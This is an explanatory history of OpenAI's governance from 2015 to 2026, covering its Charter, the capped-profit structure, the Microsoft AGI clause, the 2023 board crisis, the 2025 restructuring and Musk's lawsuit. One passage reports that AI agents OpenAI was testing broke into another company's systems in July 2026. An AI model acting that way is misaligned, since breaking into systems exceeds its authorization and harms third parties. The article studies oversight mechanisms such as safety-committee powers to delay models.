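# OpenAI and the question of who should control AGI: its leaders' statements and its legal structure, 2015–2026

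## From nonprofit laboratory to capped-profit company, 2015–2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. A group of researchers and technology investors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh its stated public purpose. Since 2018 OpenAI has described its mission in the same words: to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity.

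The mission leaves a question open. If one organization builds AGI, who should decide how people use it, and who should gain from it?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which jobs count, how many make "most", or who does the measuring, which became awkward once contracts worth billions of dollars depended on the term. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition.

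### Forms of public control

A public can control a technology in several ways. Under state ownership, the government runs the laboratory or takes over a private one (nationalization), and the people in charge answer to public officials. Under regulation, the laboratory stays in private hands, but a public agency can set conditions on its work or forbid some of it. The public also has some control over a charity. Private people run it, but the law requires them to use its assets for a stated purpose. In the United States, a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue the directors on the public's behalf if they stray from that purpose.

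Sharing a company's profits is separate from sharing control of it. A yearly dividend from an AI company gives citizens no additional say over what the company builds, and a regulator can block a product without receiving any of the profits.

It helps to ask four questions about OpenAI at each stage: who owns it, who appoints its directors, who can stop a model, and who receives the money. The answers can differ considerably. After the 2025 restructuring, for example, the nonprofit held 26% of the business but appointed all its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

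### The charity of 2015

OpenAI's founders chose to set it up as a nonprofit research company. They announced on 11 December 2015 that it would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and it would share any patents with the world. The donors included Altman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon Web Services. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Altman and Musk became co-chairs.

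One sentence of that announcement exists in two versions. In the text that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. The later copy on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The edit may only have been meant to tidy a clumsy sentence, but it removed safety as a limit on how widely OpenAI would spread the technology.

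A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may earn money and pay its staff, but it cannot distribute the surplus as profit, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents. If they don't, the attorney general can sue, but members of the public generally cannot. Altman saw freedom in this arrangement. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes a 2015 interview in which he stressed that OpenAI had no duty to shareholders and could do whatever it considered optimal.

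OpenAI was still not public in the way a government laboratory is, because voters do not choose a charity's directors and no elected official can dismiss them. Before the founding, Altman had suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in a message that appears in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. Even under that plan, the technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit". In an email to Musk, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, a governing group of five, including Musk and himself, would decide. According to Fan and Nguyen, OpenAI's first board consisted of only Altman and Musk, and Altman admitted to having very little experience with nonprofits.

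Fan and Nguyen think the founders were highly unlikely to have had the expertise to determine what was best for the rest of humanity. That seems fair, though the breadth of OpenAI's purpose was probably the bigger problem. An attorney general can ask whether a charity's directors are pursuing its purpose, but many courses of action, some of them contradictory, could pass as attempts to benefit humanity.

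### The Charter

The Charter, which OpenAI published in April 2018, has four principles. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. This is a duty of loyalty, which a company's directors normally owe to the company and its shareholders. Under "technical leadership", OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Under "cooperative orientation", it promises to work with other institutions, but it also expects safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it publishes, which was already a step back from its position in 2015.

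The remaining principle, "long-term safety", addresses OpenAI's fear that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be set in case-by-case agreements, but the Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

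If a rival laboratory announced that it would have AGI in eighteen months, OpenAI itself would have to judge whether the forecast was more likely right than wrong, whether the rival took safety seriously, and whether it had the right values. A company that did not want to stop competing could decide any of these questions against the rival.

Enforcing the promise fell mainly to the directors, who could dismiss an executive for ignoring it. The rival had no contract with OpenAI, so it could not enforce the promise, and neither could an ordinary citizen. An attorney general could act if the nonprofit abandoned its legal purpose, but that purpose is set out in its incorporation papers, not the Charter. A court would probably treat the Charter as evidence of how the directors understood the purpose, and would be less likely to enforce it line by line.

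From 2019 the Charter had some contractual force, because every investor and employee of the new for-profit arm agreed that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their own financial stake. Investors would therefore have little ground to complain if OpenAI kept its promise and gave up profits to help a rival. But the agreements gave no outsider the right to make OpenAI keep that promise.

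The stop-and-assist commitment formally remains in place. Not For Private Gain, which compares OpenAI's structure before and after October 2025, lists it as kept, along with the rest of the Charter. In April 2026, however, Altman published a new set of principles, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with the present and less with a future AGI. According to a comparison of the two documents on the website index.vn, the new one doesn't mention stepping aside for another project. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the promise may no longer apply, since it covers only a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI gets there.

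### The capped-profit company

Musk left the board in February 2018, after a quarrel among the founders over control that later reached the courts, and his financial backing effectively ended. Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders were realizing how much computing power their research would need. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Gifts on the scale of 2015 would not cover that. The founders also wrote that they knew of no legal structure that would let them raise such capital and still serve the mission.

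They therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, and called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return, as at a startup, but only up to a fixed multiple. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Most of the staff now worked for the partnership, which had around 100 people.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay investors and employees. The paperwork that investors signed began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the mission came first.

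The chain of companies later grew longer. By September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit business. Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The nonprofit's small board kept control, although many other parties could profit from OpenAI.

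For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the investment. TechCrunch gave the example of someone who put in $10 million. That investor could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake generated $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

A cap that high makes no difference unless the investment is among the most successful in history. The founders thought theirs might be, because they expected success to create orders of magnitude more value than they would owe to investors and staff. TechCrunch reported a worry that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. The critics had a point for any ordinary level of success, because the nonprofit gained nothing from an investor's share until returns passed the cap. Reaching the cap would take profits so large that only something like AGI could produce them.

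OpenAI expected to cap returns at lower multiples in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public record, says that OpenAI negotiated these later caps with each investor, and that Altman put them in "single digits" in 2021. It also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years and is six times as high after ten. The nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the caps, so its share would have kept shrinking. It had little other claim on profits. Not For Private Gain, drawing on 2023 reporting, puts its ordinary stake at about 2%. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and, with them, the nonprofit's right to the profits above them.

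### The clause that kept AGI from Microsoft

The terms covering OpenAI's technology were separate from the profit cap. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product to cover its costs would have meant changing its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Brockman saw no conflict with the founding ideals. He argued that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence went against the mission (Fortune, 2019).

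A page about OpenAI's structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, described the other half of the arrangement. The nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Microsoft eventually invested $13.75 billion, by Fan and Nguyen's figure, but did not get a seat on the board. On paper, a handful of directors could exclude the company's largest investor from its most advanced technology by deciding that it was AGI.

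This gave both companies a financial interest in how a vague term was interpreted. OpenAI stood to gain from finding that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft from denying it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a December 2024 report in The Information about an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under that agreement, AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. If the report is right, the agreement nearly reversed the clause's purpose, because a provision meant to keep AGI out of an investor's hands could take effect only when the technology was capable of paying the early investors in full.

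Microsoft (2025) announced that, under the agreement of October 2025, an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. More importantly, Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so a declaration would no longer have kept AGI from Microsoft. A verified declaration would still have ended the revenue that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would in any case lapse after 2030.

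OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. An amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April made both largely irrelevant. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this at the September 2026 briefing, when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

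In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer treats the end of the old terms as the public's biggest loss in the restructuring. Under the 2019 design, as Whitmer reads it, the nonprofit alone would have governed AGI for everyone's benefit, and Microsoft's licence would have ended. This seems an accurate account of what the documents implied, but the public never held the right itself. The right depended on the board being willing to find that AGI had been reached, which would cost its main partner a fortune, and on that finding surviving the lawsuit that would surely have followed. The expert panel might have improved on that, although The Decoder, a news site, objected that the companies with the most at stake would still be making the decision.

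### November 2023

The board never ruled on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, but it did use its other major power, to fire the chief executive. The result is the best evidence of how much control the nonprofit had. Altman had often pointed to that power himself, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

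On Friday 17 November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. That day the board met without Brockman and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. The board did not need Microsoft's permission, as Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

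According to Fan and Nguyen, the press was reporting by Saturday that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Mira Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted Altman out, wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

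Many observers concluded that formal control had failed. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, described the episode as a fight in which the for-profit and its stakeholders beat the nonprofit, even though the law and the governance structure required the opposite outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker that the board turned out to be unable to fire Altman, "and that was bad". The board controlled a legal entity, but the entity's value lay largely in people who could leave, and the employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs. If they had left, the directors would still have had authority over the company, but it would have had almost no employees. Fan and Nguyen attribute the backlash to fear of corporate instability rather than to concern about safety, and conclude that it showed business pressure could override the board.

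There is also a good case that the directors used a real power badly. They gave the public one sentence of explanation and no examples. According to Brockman, Murati was the only member of the management team who knew in advance. The directors had evidently not secured the support of the staff or of Microsoft, and at least one director changed his mind within three days. In their letter, employees accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast for safety. Fan and Nguyen, despite their concern about investors, also describe this board as small, unstable, compromised by conflicts of interest and not clearly accountable to anyone outside.

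Both accounts are probably true. If the board had laid out its evidence, it might have kept much of the staff, and the dismissal might have stood, so it is hard to conclude from this one episode that a charity can never control a company like OpenAI. But however well the board explained itself, employees would still have had financial stakes in the company and job offers from Microsoft, and a safeguard that works only if the board makes no mistakes is weak. The nonprofit's board kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive throughout. Altman returned without a board seat and rejoined the board in March 2024.

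## The restructuring and the state attorneys general, 2024–2026

The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI after Altman's return, but thirteen months later its board was planning to give up that control. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) set out a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, and would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI did not say in the post what would happen to the profit caps, but ordinary shares don't have them.

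OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure to raise enough money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By late 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it soon. OpenAI also argued that if it fell behind, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

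In April 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI's restructuring plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, rather than to build AGI first. They said the nonprofit could pursue that purpose directly by controlling a leading AI laboratory, and that no sale price would let it buy back the same influence. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

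The letter also noted that investors had asked for a simpler capital structure. That might explain dropping the caps, but not why the nonprofit had to give up control. OpenAI's public reason was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The critics replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, but could not favour them at the mission's expense.

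Later events support the critics on this point. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion while the nonprofit still had the sole right to appoint the company's directors, though its control had weakened in other ways. It is harder to say whether the mission required OpenAI to keep up with its rivals. The Charter calls for OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, but the best reason to prefer OpenAI over another builder of AGI was its duty to the public, and the December plan would have removed that duty from the business.

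### Why two states had a say

OpenAI could not safely restructure without the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in California, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first emerged. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to examine the plan, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

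On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Jennings also credited pressure from her and Bonta.

OpenAI would still remove its profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He said the change would simplify the company's structure and was "not a sale".

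Not For Private Gain (2025) called this a possible step in the right direction but argued that nonprofit control alone might achieve little. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance its public purpose against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. Only significant shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's purpose, and the campaign knew of no reported case where one had. The campaign therefore wanted OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

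### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general secured part of that. Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection on largely the same conditions. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N stock. As long as the Foundation holds this stock, only the Foundation's board can appoint the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company, or, with limited exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds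 vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In other decisions, such as what to lobby for, they still weigh those interests along with the mission. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the rule covers. The mission is also broad. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the PBC's explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety.

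The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a separate contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve what the PBC does on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a PBC director but may attend all its board meetings.

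The memorandum also gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter served only on its own board. The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in its own Class N rights. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal but cannot veto it. If the Foundation were determined to approve the proposal, the office would probably have to go to court to stop it.

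| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Final terms, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The nonprofit's board controls the company through a manager that it owns | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The Foundation alone |
| Who can stop a model | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's own directors and managers | The PBC, or the SSC against the PBC's wishes |
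| Who gets the profit | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the nonprofit | All shareholders in proportion, without caps | All shareholders in proportion, without caps; the Foundation also has a warrant |

Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That seems fair, since the nonprofit used to have authority over the whole business and can now only choose directors and veto decisions in one area.

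### The money

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In January 2025, the press had estimated the nonprofit's likely stake at about $30 billion, so its position improved considerably during the negotiations. In exchange for the stake, it lost its claim to all profits above the caps.

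The table uses a hypothetical example to show what that exchange could mean. It assumes that under the old terms the nonprofit received 2% of profits until everyone reached their caps, and all profits after that. OpenAI has never published the total profit at which everyone would reach their caps, so the table uses two invented figures, $1 trillion and $6 trillion. The higher figure allows for the caps rising by the reported 20% a year for ten years. The last column excludes the warrant and any dilution by new shares.

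| Total profits paid out (hypothetical) | Nonprofit's share, caps reached at $1 trillion | Nonprofit's share, caps reached at $6 trillion | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $4.12 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old terms become better for the Foundation once total profits pass about $1.3 trillion with the lower caps, or about $8 trillion with the higher caps. The new terms therefore leave the Foundation much better off if OpenAI earns about as much as the most profitable companies in history, but much worse off if AGI produces the kind of wealth the founders had in mind when they designed the caps.

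The warrant may recover some of the loss. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares grows with the price. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but has not disclosed how much. To match the old terms in the $10 trillion example, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share of profits to about 41% with the higher caps, or 90% with the lower ones. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for fast growth, even though the Foundation's committee may need to slow a release.

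OpenAI gives the 26% figure only as of the closing, and new investors have probably diluted the stake since then. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that it fell to 22.3%, or about $190 billion, if all the money OpenAI raised in March 2026 paid for new shares.

In the April 2025 letter, the critics warned that removing the caps could be a "massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity to shareholders. OpenAI answers that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) adds that the nonprofit now has a route to major resources before AGI arrives. This is a good point, because profits above the caps might have come too late to pay for any preparation. Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI risks, but gave no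 timetable. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of the value of its stake.

Altman's argument about competition is less convincing as a defence. If many AGI companies compete, profits may never reach the caps, and the Foundation did very well to get 26%. But in that case investors would have lost little by keeping the caps. Perhaps they disliked unfamiliar terms, as OpenAI told Bonta, or perhaps some thought enormous returns were possible and wanted a share. The critics' charge seems right only if OpenAI achieves the extreme success the caps were meant for.

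### The first year of oversight

On the day the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", arguing that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This overlooked the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in 2023, though that hardly showed effective control.

Better evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. This is sworn testimony that the committee's main power works. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee used it, so it's hard to know whether the SSC held back a dangerous model or asked for another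 week of tests. It's also unclear what would happen if the committee blocked a release that the company's revenue depended on.

Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor replied that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the business on safety, especially from the man who chairs both boards. But the question was about research, so he did not quite admit that the Foundation leaves safety to the business.

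In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's conduct against 20 commitments from the settlement. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it saw no public sign of a breach. It rated three as potential breaches: the mission-only rule on safety, the resources the PBC owes the Foundation, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent. The reviewers are committed opponents of the restructuring, but they gave OpenAI credit where they could. Their more basic complaint is that much of the evidence is secret. OpenAI has published neither the contract that is supposed to contain the SSC's right of approval nor the 2024 board document that defines its authority.

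The reviewers also found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to oversee the PBC, which would leave the work to part-time directors. After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI gave the SSC oversight of its investigation. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs. OpenAI also paused some training and testing of its Astra model in August. The review treats that pause as an application of OpenAI's safety policy and doesn't mention any SSC involvement.

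Most of the Foundation directors who supervise the PBC also sit on its board. When the review came out, this was true of all ten except Kolter. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Shared directors know the business well, but if the PBC's board made a bad decision, the Foundation's board could correct it only by overruling or dismissing most of its own members. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also run companies that are OpenAI customers.

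On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. His appointment is probably the most substantial improvement in the Foundation's oversight since the restructuring, because it gave the SSC a specialist who takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

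The California memorandum called for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which might have meant moving an existing director off the PBC's board. OpenAI instead added a new person, which did little to reduce the overlap: nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. In *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment, campaigners accept that the appointment met the requirement but call it the bare minimum.

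The PBC's first annual report on its mission had not appeared by early September 2026, some weeks before the first anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover the SSC's interventions, its staff, and what it learned about safety incidents. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply with a much vaguer one.

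### The share listing and the states' next moves

In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share listing, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right belongs to the Class N stock. The Foundation would keep it even if new shareholders diluted its stake in the ordinary shares to 10%.

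The greater risk is that the Foundation gives up the right. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to surrender the Class N stock. If new investors demanded the surrender, nine of the eleven people deciding would also be directors of the company seeking their money. They would still owe their duty to the mission, and the attorneys general could sue if they ignored it. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract would survive a listing.

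States have meanwhile turned to laws that apply to any business. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that, days after the June filing, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC over the July incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

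The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. In the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. If Bonta's account is accurate, he did not get the information he needed from those meetings. If he wins in court, a judge could impose conditions directly on the PBC without waiting for the Foundation to act.

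## Elon Musk's lawsuit and what it left undecided, 2024–2026

Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor in a California state court in February 2024, more than two years before Bonta sued. He started again in federal court that August. He said that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which legally bound OpenAI to use them for a particular charitable purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking that trust by turning OpenAI into a closed, commercial company, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also said that Microsoft had knowingly helped.

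In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) that a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for something specific, such as medical research, can. Musk therefore had to show that he had attached terms to the roughly $38 million he gave between 2016 and 2020. He said the terms were that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source, sharing its technology for anyone to use. He had no gift agreement that recorded either term. When Gonzalez Rogers asked in February 2025 why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract, his lawyer Marc Toberoff answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025).

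### What the founders wanted in 2017 and 2018

By 2017 the founders thought building AGI would take more money than donors would provide. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk discussed a for-profit too, but he wanted control of it, and the others would not agree. In an email that September, Sutskever and Brockman warned him that the proposed structure could give him absolute power over AGI, even though OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship".

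On 20 September Musk ended the talks. He told the others either to do something on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board.

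Brockman was less sure in his private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained during the case. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after talking to Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk.

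In February 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that his car company would pay for the research. The others refused, and he left the board that month. He kept paying OpenAI's office rent until September 2020, spending just under $10 million on it after he left.

Musk argues that his co-founders reassured him to keep him donating while they planned to take the charity for themselves. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argues that nobody promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control.

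The notes are good evidence that Brockman doubted his own assurances. They are weaker evidence of a wrong against the public, because he was troubled by converting without Musk, not by converting at all. OpenAI's account explains why Musk was angry, but a donor who wants control can still be misled. Musk insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but a charity that relied on Tesla for money would have depended heavily on him as Tesla's chief executive.

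### The injunction and the $97.4 billion bid

In November 2024 Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion until the case was over. While she was considering the request, he sent the board a $97.375 billion offer from a group of buyers for all of OpenAI's assets. The board turned it down. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the offer contradicted his lawsuit. This was a fair objection, because he was trying to buy assets that he argued had to stay in the charity. Musk's lawyers called the offer irrelevant.

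The bid may still have helped the nonprofit by showing the attorneys general that a buyer had offered about three times what the press expected the nonprofit's stake to be worth. However, Musk would also have been paying for control.

On 4 March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she called Musk's chance of proving a trust a "toss-up", which was too weak to justify such an unusual step. She also wrote that if a trust existed, protecting it would be in the public interest. Donors to a nonprofit get tax deductions, and she agreed with Musk that using this public subsidy to fund a conversion to a for-profit would cause "significant and irreparable harm". She offered an early trial on that claim.

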